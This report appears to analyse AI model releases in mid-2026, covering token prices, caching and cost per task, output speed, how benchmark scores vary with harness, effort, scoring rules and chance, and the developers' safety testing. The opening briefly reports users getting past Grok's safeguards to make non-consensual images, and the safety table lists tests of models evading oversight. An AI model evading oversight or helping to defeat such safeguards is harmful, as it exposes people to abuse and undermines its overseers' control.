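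SpaceXAI had more reason than most companies to address the subject. Early in 2026, TechSpot reported that people had used Grok to make images of others without their consent. The company added safeguards, but users reportedly got around them, and the European Union opened an investigation.

### Why one total says little about progress

LLM Gateway's catalogue lists all 111 of its entries for 2026 as large language models, but 24 of them generate images or video. The mix changes a great deal from month to month, so the monthly totals don't show the pace of releases in either field. June and July have 17 entries each, but seven of June's are image or video generators and none of July's are.

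Even separate counts would give a second edition of Qwen Image 3.0 the same weight as Seedance 2.5, which doubled the length of a clip. The improvements also can't be added up, because a gain of 17 percentage points on a programming test can't be converted into Elo points or 15 more seconds of video.

Progress in one field can also improve the other without adding to the count. Qwen-Image-2.0 uses one of Alibaba's language models to rewrite prompts and another model, which reads text and images, to interpret them. If Alibaba replaced either with a better one, the pictures might improve even if the image generator stayed the same.

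## Prices, speed and the cost of a task

In August 2026, output tokens cost about four times as much on Claude Opus 5 as on Grok 4.6. But in tests by Artificial Analysis (2026), the average task cost only about 2.4 times as much on Opus 5. The cost of a task depends on the listed price, how many tokens the model uses, and how many of those tokens qualify for a discount.

### What customers pay for

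Developers charge different rates for three kinds of token. Input tokens are everything the customer's software sends, such as instructions, files and the earlier conversation. Output tokens are everything the model generates, including its reasoning. They cost more than input tokens because a model can process many input tokens at once but has to generate output one token at a time. Cached tokens are input that the provider has recently processed for the same customer. The provider charges less for them because it has stored the intermediate results and does not have to repeat the calculation.

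The table lists the three American language models from the August count and some OpenAI and Anthropic models they competed with. Prices are per million tokens.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | $0.75 | $0.075 | $3.75 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | $1.25 | None known | $4.25 |
| Grok 4.6 | $2.00 | $0.50 | $6.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.00 | $0.20 | $12.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, to 20 August | $5.00 | $0.50 | $30.00 |
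| GPT-5.6 Sol, from 21 August | $4.00 | $0.40 | $20.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $25.00 |

The Gemini price is an introductory offer. Google DeepMind states in the model card that both Gemini rates will double on 1 January 2027. The card is also the source for Meta's price.

Long prompts can cost extra. SpaceXAI doubles every rate for a request once the prompt reaches 200,000 tokens, so sending 199,000 tokens to Grok 4.6 costs $0.40 and sending 201,000 costs $0.80. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a similar surcharge above 272,000 tokens.

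OpenAI and Anthropic also charge 25% more than the normal input price to store tokens in the cache. Reading them back costs 90% less than that normal price, so caching saves money the first time the customer reuses them. Anthropic stores tokens for five minutes by default, according to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026), and OpenAI promised to store them for at least 30 minutes in an announcement that Willison (2026) quoted.

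### What one task costs

Caching matters most for agents because a model has no memory between requests, so the harness has to resend the whole history of the task at every turn.

Suppose an agent starts with 11,000 tokens of instructions and files. Each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the history, of which the model generates 1,250 and its tools return 750. Over 40 turns, the harness sends 2 million input tokens and the model generates 50,000 output tokens, even though the last and longest prompt has only 89,000 tokens.

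Without caching, this task costs 2 × $2 + 0.05 × $6 = $4.30 on Grok 4.6. With 80% of the input cached, it costs 0.4 × $2 + 1.6 × $0.50 + 0.05 × $6 = $1.90.

| Model | No caching | 80% of input cached |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | $1.69 | $0.61 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, from January 2027 | $3.38 | $1.22 |
| Grok 4.6 | $4.30 | $1.90 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11.25 | $4.05 |

Anthropic's charge for storing new input could add up to $0.50 to the cached cost for Opus 5. About 96% of the input in this example repeats earlier material, so it is cautious to assume that 80% is read from the cache. That share falls if the agent waits so long for a tool that the stored results expire, or if the harness rewrites the history so that it no longer matches them.

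Caching saves less on Grok 4.6 than on the other two models because SpaceXAI's discount is 75% rather than 90%. The company kept Grok 4.5's input and output prices but raised the cached price from $0.30 to $0.50. The same task with the same caching would have cost $1.58 on Grok 4.5, so switching to Grok 4.6 could raise an agent's bill by a fifth.

### Why equal token counts mislead

Models rarely use the same number of tokens for the same job. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* describes a private test of 91 office tasks, in which an agent searches a company's files and produces spreadsheets, presentations and memos. Grok 4.6 took about 53 turns per task, and Opus 5 at its highest effort took about 103.

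Artificial Analysis also gives an average input per task of about 0.5 billion tokens for Grok 4.6 and 2.0 billion for Opus 5, but these must be totals for the whole test. Two billion tokens over 103 turns would be about 19 million per turn, and Opus 5 accepts only one million at a time. Two billion tokens would also cost $1,000 even at the cached price, whereas Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports an average of $17.79 per task. Dividing the totals by the test's 91 tasks gives about 5.5 million input tokens per task for Grok 4.6 and 22 million for Opus 5.

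Opus 5 therefore took about twice as many turns and used four times as much input. Resending the history each turn produces roughly this pattern, because later prompts are longer. In the example above, an agent that took 80 turns instead of 40 would use 7.2 million input tokens instead of 2 million.

Cached input costs $0.50 per million tokens on both models. If all the input had been cached, it would have cost about $2.75 per task on Grok 4.6 and $11 on Opus 5, with the difference due entirely to the number of tokens. The real input costs were higher because new material is never cached the first time.

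The extra work may be worth paying for, since Opus 5 scored 1,720 on AA-Briefcase, against 1,577 for Grok 4.6. Customers can also choose a lower effort setting. At high effort, two steps below the maximum, Opus 5 still scored 1,606, and its cost per task fell to $10.41.

An average cost per task includes the tasks that the model gets wrong. In June, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), Claude Fable 5 cost more than $31 per task and met every requirement on only 3% of tasks. A customer who could use only flawless work would have paid about $1,000 per usable result. Most customers can correct a partly wrong spreadsheet, but the listed prices don't include the time that takes.

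### Measured cost per task

The most useful figures for comparing models are the costs of running them on the same tasks. Artificial Analysis calculates these for the benchmarks in its Intelligence Index. It multiplies the input, cached and output tokens each model used by their prices, then calculates a weighted average cost per task.

| Model and reasoning effort | Cost per task | Measured in |
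|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, high | $0.40 | August |
| Muse Spark 1.2, xhigh | $0.40 | August |
| Grok 4.6, high | $0.84 | August |
| Kimi K3 | $0.84 | August |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | $1.54 | July |
| Claude Opus 5, max | $2.03 | July |
| Claude Fable 5, max | $2.75 | July |

The figure for Sol comes from *Claude Debuts Another Opus* and predates Sol's August price cut. The July and August figures may also come from slightly different versions of the Index, and the cost per task can differ widely between versions. On a much later version, Artificial Analysis put Opus 5 at $11.82 per task, although its token prices had not changed.

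Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash cost the same per task, although Muse Spark's input price was two-thirds higher. Muse Spark probably used fewer tokens. Tokens for Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller Anthropic model, cost 60% less than those for the older Claude Opus 4.8, but its average task cost only 15% less, $1.53 against $1.80. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that at maximum effort Sonnet 5 took about three times as many turns on office tasks as the previous Sonnet.

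A new version can also cost more to use at the same token price. Opus 5 has the same prices as Opus 4.8 but cost 13% more per task.

Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash will bring a similar increase when its introductory discount ends. Artificial Analysis found that the model cost 30% less per task than Gemini 3.6 Flash, but it seems to have compared the new model's introductory price with the old model's full price. At the full price, which customers will pay in January, Gemini 3.7 Flash would cost about $0.80 per task, roughly 40% more than Gemini 3.6 Flash.

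Running Grok 4.6 at low effort instead of high cuts its cost per task from $0.84 to $0.25, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.7 Flash vs Grok 4.6*, but also lowers its Index score from 61 to 52. Gemini 3.7 Flash at medium effort scores higher than 52 and costs about the same ($0.26).

### How fast the models are

The usual measure of speed is output tokens per second, the rate at which tokens arrive once the model has started to reply. It leaves out the wait before the first token.

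Artificial Analysis measured about 340 tokens per second for Gemini 3.7 Flash before its release, nearly three times the rate of GPT-5.6 Terra. Speeds change with demand and the provider's computers, and a later measurement was about 280. Grok 4.6 produced about 55. At 280 and 55 tokens per second, the 50,000 output tokens in the example above would take about three minutes on Gemini 3.7 Flash and about 15 minutes on Grok 4.6.

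A faster model doesn't always finish sooner, because it may write more. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 304 tokens per second and 1.3 minutes per task for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Gemini 3.7 Flash generated tokens faster but took 1.7 minutes per task. If both models spent nearly all of that time generating tokens, the new one wrote about 45% more tokens per task. This is consistent with the estimated rise in cost at equal prices, and it suggests that some of the new model's higher scores come from working longer on each task.

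Running tools usually takes less time than generating tokens. On AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that tools accounted for about 12% of the total time. Claude Fable 5, for example, generated about 139,000 tokens per task at 91 tokens per second, which takes 25 minutes, and running its tools added another three minutes.

Some developers charge more for faster service. SpaceXAI offers a faster edition of Grok 4.6 at twice the standard price, according to SiliconANGLE, so the example task would cost $8.60 without caching. On 30 July, OpenAI introduced Fast mode for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is up to 2.5 times as fast as the standard service and costs twice as much. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* promises large business customers more than 80 tokens per second.

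A provider can usually make a model faster by processing fewer customers' requests together, but this raises the cost of each one.

OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), published on 13 August, announced a service that runs Sol on special hardware from the chip company Cerebras at up to 750 tokens per second. OpenAI said this was up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies that the standard service produces about 54 tokens per second, much like Grok 4.6. Only a small group of customers could use Ultrafast at first, and OpenAI did not publish a price. Its own engineers tried the service during system failures, when a delay of a few minutes can be expensive. The extra speed would matter much less for a job that runs overnight.

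### OpenAI's price cuts

OpenAI cut the prices of all three GPT-5.6 models within six weeks of launch. On 30 July, it cut the price of Luna, the smallest, by 80%, from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens and from $6 to $1.20 per million output tokens. It cut Terra's price by 20%. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) noted that developers often wait months before cutting a new model's price, and that OpenAI had waited three weeks.

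Sol also became cheaper on 21 August, the day after WION's article. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), the input price fell by 20% and the output price by a third, with both cuts lasting until at least 21 November. Without caching, the cost of the example task fell by 22%, from $11.50 to $9.00.

OpenAI attributed the July cuts to efficiency. It reported in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) that Sol had rewritten some of the programs that run it, which helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20%. Sol's experiments also improved the efficiency of token generation by more than 15%. Sol did this partly by finding calculations that the software could do in advance or skip, according to OpenAI's account, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*.

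Savings of that size could pay for the cut to Terra, but not an 80% cut to Luna. OpenAI may have made other savings on Luna, accepted a smaller profit, or set the original price too high. Competition probably contributed too. Axios pointed to pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models, and Reuters' *OpenAI Cuts Developer Pricing For Frontier GPT-5.6 Sol Model* (2026) linked the August cut to competition from Anthropic and Chinese developers.

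OpenAI also advertised that Luna beat Claude Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam at almost 99% lower cost per task. That comparison overstates Luna's advantage, because Fable 5's safeguards had routed many of the test's tasks to a weaker model.

### Whether price and speed had replaced ability

WION argued that competition among developers had moved from ability to delivery. Price and speed are the easiest parts of delivery to measure, and developers were clearly competing on both. Axios' *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model* reported that Google's introductory price for Gemini 3.7 Flash was half the launch price of Gemini 3.6 Flash. Constellation Research considered price competition the main point of that release, because large companies were worried about their AI budgets. Axios called price "a decisive advantage for many users".

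But developers were still competing on ability. Grok 4.6 scored five points higher on the Intelligence Index than Grok 4.5, released five weeks earlier, and Gemini 3.7 Flash gained four points in three weeks. Both also made large gains on long programming tasks.

Customers were also still willing to pay for ability. Opus 5, which had the highest Index score, cost about a third more per task than Sol, yet Reuters named Anthropic among the competitors putting pressure on OpenAI. A more expensive rival would have been less of a threat if buyers had cared mainly about price.

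Price probably became more important because more models had reached a similar level. Grok 4.6 and Sol both scored 61 in August, and Kimi K3 scored slightly lower. A customer choosing among them had little reason to pay $1.54 per task for Sol when the other two cost $0.84 each.

Google's next release shows that developers still accepted higher costs for better results. Gemini 3.8 Flash, released on 2 September, had the same token prices as Gemini 3.7 Flash, but Artificial Analysis' *Google has released Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reports that the new model scored three points higher and cost $0.58 per task, about 40% more.

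## How the models' abilities were tested, and how soon

Of the seven language models in WION's count, four had an outside test result on the day of release, and two more had one within nine days. The seventh, ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Turbo, has no known outside result, so buyers in August seem to have had only ByteDance's own scores for it. Most of the early outside results were a single overall score or rank, and a model's score could shift by several points depending on the test software, the effort setting or luck.

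### How long buyers waited

The table gives the first known score that came from someone other than the developer. It includes Kimi K3 because WION mentioned it.

| Model | Release date | First outside result | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.1 Turbo | 23 or 24 June | None known | – |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | Arena rating for web development, at launch | 0 |
| Ling 3.0 Flash | 27 July | Artificial Analysis, 5 August | 9 |
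| Qwen3.8 Max | 3 August | Arena ranks for text and images, 3 August | 0 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August | Artificial Analysis, 5 August | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August | Artificial Analysis and others, 12 August | 0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August | Artificial Analysis, 13 August | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | Artificial Analysis, 18 August | 4 |

Arena, the voting site that ranks image generators, also ranks language models. In its launch announcement for Qwen3.8 Max, Alibaba cited the model's Arena ranks (fifth for text and second for images), so people must have voted on the model while it was still a preview. Kimi K3 had a preliminary Arena rating at launch, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Artificial Analysis (2026) published Kimi K3's Intelligence Index score a day later.

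WION's worry was justified for Seed 2.1 Turbo. ByteDance dates the model's release to 23 June and DataNorth to 24 June. DataNorth wrote at the time that independent scrutiny was still to come. In *ByteDance Seed: Seed 2.1 Turbo*, the reseller Puter says ByteDance's claim that the Seed 2.1 family matches GPT-5.5 is unverified. When WION's article appeared, customers had been able to use the model for about eight weeks.

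Artificial Analysis, the main tester, seems to have kept up with the releases. Its home page lists ten language-model evaluations in the twelve days from 30 July to 10 August, one of them a repeat of Kimi K3 at low effort. By comparison, WION counted eleven releases in twenty days, four of which were not language models. The firm had also kept up during a busier week in July. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) came out the day after the last launch and gave scores for all six models.

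Early results are limited because only automated tests and quick votes can produce them within hours. A few hours after Kimi K3's release, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that early benchmarks and viral demonstrations might overstate the model's reliability in real work.

### Who ran the tests of Grok 4.6

Grok 4.6 had more results from outside testers at launch than any of the other models. SpaceXAI's model card lists 21 tests of ability, not counting those for dangerous skills. Outside companies ran 14, Cursor ran one, and SpaceXAI ran six. The table shows the tests of coding and office work, and Grok 4.6's rank among the models SpaceXAI chose to show.

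| Who ran it | Test | What it measures | Grok 4.6's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | CursorBench 3.2 | Coding in Cursor | 1st of 9 |
| Databricks | OfficeQA Pro | Questions about office documents | 1st of 4 |
| Vals AI | Legal Agent Benchmark | Long legal tasks | 1st of 5 |
| Artificial Analysis | GDPval-AA v2 | Professional documents | 2nd of 11 |
| Artificial Analysis | AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 2nd of 9 |
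| Mercor | APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and legal projects | 3rd of 9 |
| Mercor | APEX-SWE | Connecting software and diagnosing faults | 3rd of 9 |
| Cognition | FrontierCode v1.1 | Quality of finished code | 3rd of 9 |
| Harbor | Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Difficult tasks in a terminal | 4th of 7 |
| Datacurve | DeepSWE v1.1 | Long software-engineering tasks | Joint 5th of 9 |
| Abundant AI | SWE-Marathon v1.1 | Very long software projects | 6th of 8 |

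The other four outside tests covered the design of circuits and mechanical parts. Grok 4.6 came first on three of the 14 outside tests, three of SpaceXAI's own six, and Cursor's. These numbers are small, and SpaceXAI wrote its tests around work it cares about, but the difference is a reason to give the outside results more weight.

Cursor helped develop Grok 4.6, and its users' work was part of the training data. CursorBench consists of realistic tasks from the same kind of work, run in Cursor's own harness. A first place on it is useful to someone who codes in Cursor, but is weak evidence of how good the model is elsewhere.

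Some of the other testers also had commercial interests. Databricks, which ran OfficeQA Pro, resells Grok 4.6. Cognition sells its own coding model, SWE-1.7, which competes with Grok, though SWE-1.7 came last in Cognition's results.

SpaceXAI also revised the card on 17 August, five days after the release. It corrected four results, added a test of mechanical design and moved one of its internal tests to harder tasks.

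### What access before release changes

Developers usually have to give testers early access to a model for results to appear on release day. The tester runs its benchmarks over a private connection and waits until the announcement to publish. Artificial Analysis tested Gemini 3.7 Flash this way at all three effort levels, and Meta gave the firm early access to Muse Spark 1.2. The firm also tested Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 before their release, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

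Early access probably saves only a few days on automated tests. Terminal-Bench 2.1, for example, has 89 tasks, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes running each one three times, usually with a two-hour limit per attempt. Those attempts could take 534 hours if run one after another, but a tester can run them at the same time on separate virtual computers and finish in an afternoon. Early access would save much more time on a test that needs weeks of work by human experts.

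An outside tester with early access still chooses the tasks, the harness and the grading, but the developer decides who gets access and can refuse when it expects a poor result. Launch-day scores could therefore look better on average than later scores.

Artificial Analysis has published unflattering results on launch days. On 21 July, it reported in *Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) that Gemini 3.6 Flash was no more intelligent than the model it replaced, although Google had provided early access. It also reported that the cost per task had risen from $0.29 to $0.40 with Muse Spark 1.2.

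The firm still has ties to the industry it measures. In November it launched a benchmark with Google DeepMind. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article in the AI researcher Andrew Ng's newsletter The Batch, disclosed that Ng has invested in the firm. A tester that depends on early access also has a reason to stay on good terms with developers. None of this shows that any score is wrong, but it is a good reason to want more than one tester.

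A developer has the most freedom in its own model card, where it chooses which results to print. If two equally good models took 20 tests, each would win about ten by luck, and a developer that printed only its model's wins would make it appear to have won every test. SpaceXAI still printed losses in its card for Grok 4.6, which lost most of the outside tests listed there. Google also printed a loss, putting the Intelligence Index at the top of its results even though Gemini 3.7 Flash scored a point below GPT-5.6 Terra.

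WION also mentioned criticism of how Meta had presented its benchmark results. The criticism appears to concern Llama 4, which came out in April 2025 according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026). Meta had promoted a high Arena rating that belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, not to the version people could download. By August 2026 the episode was 16 months old and Meta had reorganised its AI work, so it is weak evidence about Muse Spark 1.2, which outsiders tested before its release.

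### What the Intelligence Index measures

The Index is a weighted average of other tests. From 6 August until early September, it combined nine of them:

- GDPval-AA v2: professional documents and analyses
- τ³-Banking: customer service for a bank, using software tools
- Terminal-Bench 2.1: work in a terminal
- SciCode: scientific programming
- Humanity's Last Exam: expert academic questions
- GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions
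- CritPt: research-level physics
- AA-Omniscience: factual knowledge, with separate scores for accuracy and for avoiding false answers
- AA-LCR: reasoning over long documents

In September, after several of the tests had changed, Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)とGLM-5.2 (max)* gave GLM-5.3 an Index score of 45. Two of the Index's tests produce ratings like those in chess, which the firm converts to percentages by subtracting 500 and dividing by 20, so a rating of 1,515 becomes 50.8%.

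| Test | GLM-5.3's result | Weight | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 1,515 (50.8%) | 15% | 7.6 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | 1,676 (58.8%) | 10% | 5.9 |
| SciCode | 59% | 10% | 5.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 42% | 10% | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 10% | 4.2 |
| AA-LCR | 80% | 5% | 4.0 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 62% | 5% | 3.1 |
| CritPt | 19% | 10% | 1.9 |
| GDP.pdf | 11% | 10% | 1.1 |
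| AA-Omniscience | Remainder | 15% | About 7.1 |

The weights given to the tests involve judgement. GLM-5.3 can't read images, so on GDP.pdf, a test of long professional documents, it received only the extracted text. That test had no weight in August, 10% in September and 5% from October. The change in weight alone would have made a text-only model look relatively worse in September.

A higher average can also hide a decline in one of its parts. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 declined to answer more of the AA-Omniscience questions than its predecessor did. Its accuracy fell from 41% to 38%, and its rate of false answers fell from 38% to 28%. The Index then gave accuracy a weight of 8% and avoiding false answers a weight of 4%, so the model lost 0.24 points for the first change and gained 0.40 for the second, a net gain of 0.16.

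### Why Grok 4.6 went from 61 to 31

Grok 4.6 scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's tests on the day of its release. Its page on the firm's website later showed 31, because the firm had by then removed seven of the nine tests behind the first score and revised the other two.

Artificial Analysis changes the tests when the best models score too high for the results to separate them. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced the first of the autumn changes on 4 September, dropping GPQA Diamond for that reason. Later that month, it replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the much harder version 4.0. GLM-5.3 had scored 88.2% on the old version in Z.AI's own test, but scored 42% on the new one. Because the test has a weight of 10%, this change alone would lower the model's Index score by about 4.6 points. Version 5 of the Index followed in October with new tests of coding and science.

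The table shows rounded scores for several models on successive versions. A dash means that no score is known.

| Model | 4.0, from January | 4.1, from June | 4.1.1, from 6 August | 4.3, September | 5, from October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65 | 60 | 62 | – | – |
| Muse Spark (April) | 52 | 43 | – | – | – |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | – | 54 | 57 | – | – |
| Kimi K3 | – | 57 | 60 | – | – |
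| Grok 4.6 | – | – | 61 | – | 31 |
| GLM-5.3 | – | – | 60 | 45 | 32 |

Claude Fable 5's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index fell within a week of the model's release, from 64.9 on 9 June to 60 on 16 June, when Artificial Analysis (2026) scored it on a new version of the index. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports a larger drop in January, from 73 to about 50 for the top scores, when version 4.0 replaced version 3.

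Models' rankings can change along with their Index scores. Grok 4.6 was one point ahead of GLM-5.3 in August but one point behind it on version 5, even though Grok's later score came from a higher effort setting. A one-point difference is too small to show which model is better.

On 6 August, in the middle of the releases that WION counted, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that grade written answers and adopted a corrected version of τ³-Banking. The old grader had sometimes marked an agent wrong when it made a false start and then recovered. Muse Spark 1.2, released the day before, gained 2.7 points. Its τ³-Banking score was 27% on 5 August, and Artificial Analysis (2026) later reported 35%.

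Most models' scores changed by less than a point, according to the firm, but the leading models gained more. Claude Opus 5 went from 61 to 63 and GPT-5.6 Sol from 59 to 61. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 56 in August, four points above the regraded score of 52 for Gemini 3.6 Flash, which Google DeepMind correctly used in the model card. A reader comparing launch-day articles could wrongly conclude that the gain was six points, because the older model scored 50 in July.

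Old models eventually drop out of the comparison. Artificial Analysis's current page for Muse Spark 1.2 gives no Index score, so readers can't use the Index to compare it with the autumn models.

### Why one model gets different scores

Published scores for the same model on the same benchmark often differ. Google itself published different scores for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The table compares those in its model card with those in Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash*.

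| Test | 3.6 Flash, card | 3.6 Flash, guide | 3.7 Flash, card | 3.7 Flash, guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 48.6% | 49.0% | 65.3% | 63.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 78.0% | 73.0% | 85.8% | 85.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 51.2% (Verified) | 37.4% | 53.6% (Verified) | 45.7% |

On Terminal-Bench, the new model gained 7.8 points according to the card and 12.1 according to the guide, mostly because the two list different scores for the old model. On Humanity's Last Exam, the model gained 2.4 points on the edition the card uses, HLE-Verified, and 8.3 on the edition the guide uses. The guide doesn't give the harness or the effort setting, so readers can't tell what caused the other differences.

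#### Harness

Meta reported that Muse Spark 1.2 scored 82.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 using Meta's own harness, Muse Code. Artificial Analysis measured 80% using Terminus 2, the harness it uses for every model on that test.

A common harness makes it easier to compare the models themselves, while each developer's own harness is closer to what its customers use. SpaceXAI mixed the two approaches. On SWE-Marathon, each model ran in its own developer's harness. On DeepSWE, Grok 4.6 ran in mini-swe-agent, a public harness, and SpaceXAI used the best published score for each competitor.

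#### Reasoning effort

Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 56 on the Index at high effort, 53 at medium and 51 at low. Google's guide gives medium as the default, so customers who don't change the setting get a model that scores three points below the advertised figure. According to Artificial Analysis, Grok 4.6 scored 59 at medium, two points below its score at high, while GLM-5.3 had a larger difference, scoring 32 at maximum effort and 23 at low on version 5 of the Index.

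Comparisons between companies often use unequal settings. In most of SpaceXAI's charts, Grok 4.6 ran at high effort while competitors ran at their maximum effort, which put Grok at a disadvantage.

#### Choice of tests and scoring rules

Google told reporters that Gemini 3.7 Flash had outperformed comparable Anthropic and OpenAI models on nine benchmarks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google launches Gemini 3.7 Flash for coding, AI agent projects* (2026). Gemini 3.7 Flash's model card lists 17 benchmarks besides the Index. It compares the model with the mid-priced Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, not the stronger Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

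The scoring rule can matter even more than the choice of test. Artificial Analysis and Vals AI ran different versions of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey. Artificial Analysis counted the share of individual requirements that a model met, and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 90.7%. Vals AI gave credit for a task only if the model met every requirement, and Grok 4.6 came first with 15.8%. These scores are compatible with similar ability. If each task had 20 independent requirements and a model met 90.7% of them, it would complete about 14% of the tasks perfectly (0.907 to the power of 20).

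AutomationBench, a test of routine business work in simulated apps, shows a similar difference. Artificial Analysis checks whether the agent completed its objectives and whether it broke any rules. An agent that completes three of a task's four objectives scores 75%. If it completes all four but breaks a rule, such as changing a record it should not touch, it scores zero.

Under those rules, Gemini 3.7 Flash came first with 62.7%, ahead of Kimi K3 with 53%. But Google's own card lists Gemini at 30.4%, and Z.AI's table lists Kimi K3 at 46.7%, which would reverse their order. Google probably used a stricter rule that gives no credit for partly finished tasks, and Z.AI may have used a different set of tasks.

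#### Test questions in the training data

Many benchmarks are public, so their questions and answers can end up in the text a developer collects for training. A model can then repeat a solution it has already seen. If a model would otherwise solve half of a 100-task test but has memorised the solutions to ten tasks, its expected score rises from 50% to 55%.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a model has memorised a test, because developers rarely publish their training data. No evidence has emerged that any of the August models did so. The nearest case is Grok 4.6 on CursorBench, where the training records and the test tasks came from the same kind of work. SpaceXAI could have trained the model on very similar tasks without including any of the test questions.

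Testers can make it harder for developers to tune models to a test by keeping its questions private. In September, Artificial Analysis raised the weight of private material in the Index from 20% to 40% for this reason. SpaceXAI chose DeepSWE partly because it considered the test highly resistant to such tuning.

#### Chance

A benchmark is a sample of tasks, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. For a model that solves a share p of n tasks, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 65.3% on DeepSWE's 113 tasks, so its standard error is √(0.653 × 0.347 ÷ 113), or about 4.5 percentage points. Google's two figures for the model differ by 1.6 points, which is equivalent to fewer than two tasks.

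| Test | Tasks | Model | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI's internal engineering test | 29 | Grok 4.6 | 61.1% | Up to 9.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | Grok 4.6 | 88.4% | 3.4 points |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 100 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 43.6% | 5.0 points |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 113 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.3% | 4.5 points |
| AutomationBench-AA | 657 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 62.7% | Up to 1.9 points |

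Two of the errors are upper limits because those tests can give partial credit, which reduces the variation. Repeating each task reduces the error due to luck on a single attempt, but not the error due to a test having only 89 or 113 tasks.

When two models take a test, both scores are uncertain, so the standard error of the gap between them is about 1.4 times that of one score. A common rule is to take a gap seriously if it is at least twice its standard error, or about 13 points on DeepSWE. Gemini 3.7 Flash's gain of 16.7 points over 3.6 Flash is well above that threshold, while Grok 4.6's gain of 11.9 points over Grok 4.5 is slightly below it. Meta's gain of 6.3 points between its two Muse Spark models and Opus 5's lead of seven points over Grok 4.6 are both well below it.

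This rule is too strict when the tester has both models' results on each task, because the models attempted the same tasks. Suppose Grok 4.6 solved 20 tasks that Grok 4.5 failed, and failed 7 that Grok 4.5 solved. The net gain is 13 tasks, which is close to the actual gain. Its standard error is roughly the square root of 20 + 7, or 5.2 tasks, so the gain is 2.5 times its standard error and very unlikely to be luck. Model cards usually give only the totals, so readers have to use the stricter rule.

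Many of the claimed first places rest on leads too small to show which model is better. Google's lead over Claude Sonnet 5 on FrontierCode was 0.9 points, less than one task in 100. SpaceXAI's chart for GDPval-AA puts Grok 4.6 second with a rating of 1,753, ahead of Claude Fable 5 with 1,741. With that lead, Grok's work would be expected to win 51.7% of comparisons against Fable 5's. Artificial Analysis, which ran the test, considered Grok 4.6 statistically indistinguishable from both Fable 5 and Qwen3.8 Max, which SpaceXAI's chart leaves out. By contrast, Gemini 3.7 Flash's lead of almost ten points over Kimi K3 on AutomationBench-AA is more than three times its standard error, because that test has 657 tasks.

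## Safety tests and what the developers published

Google and SpaceXAI each published safety results for their August language models within days of release. Google added its full report on dangerous capabilities up to three weeks later, and SpaceXAI corrected four test results after five days. Both companies ran most of the tests themselves.

| | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | 13 August | 12 August |
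| First safety document | Model card, online by 15 August | Model card dated 12 August |
| Behaviour tests | Five automated tests, plus attempts by specialists to make the model misbehave | Automated tests of harmful requests, self-harm and honesty |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Weapons, hacking, manipulation, AI research, evading oversight | Weapons and hacking |
| Outside testers | None named in the card | Scale AI for one test; unnamed companies for hacking |
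| Later changes | Full report by 3 September | Corrected card on 17 August |

Behaviour tests measure how often a model gives harmful or dishonest answers in normal use, while capability tests measure how much it could help someone do serious damage, for example by building a weapon. Testers often run capability tests with the safeguards off, because a refusal would hide what the model can do.

### Gemini 3.7 Flash

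#### Changes in behaviour

Google compares each Flash model with the one before it on five automated tests. The table gives the changes in percentage points for three consecutive versions. The figures come from Google DeepMind's July card, the August card and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026).

| Test | 3.5 to 3.6 Flash | 3.6 to 3.7 Flash | 3.7 to 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to text (lower is better) | −1.35 | +1.17 | −0.4 |
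| Unsafe answers in several languages (lower is better) | −5.45 | −0.48 | +5.4 |
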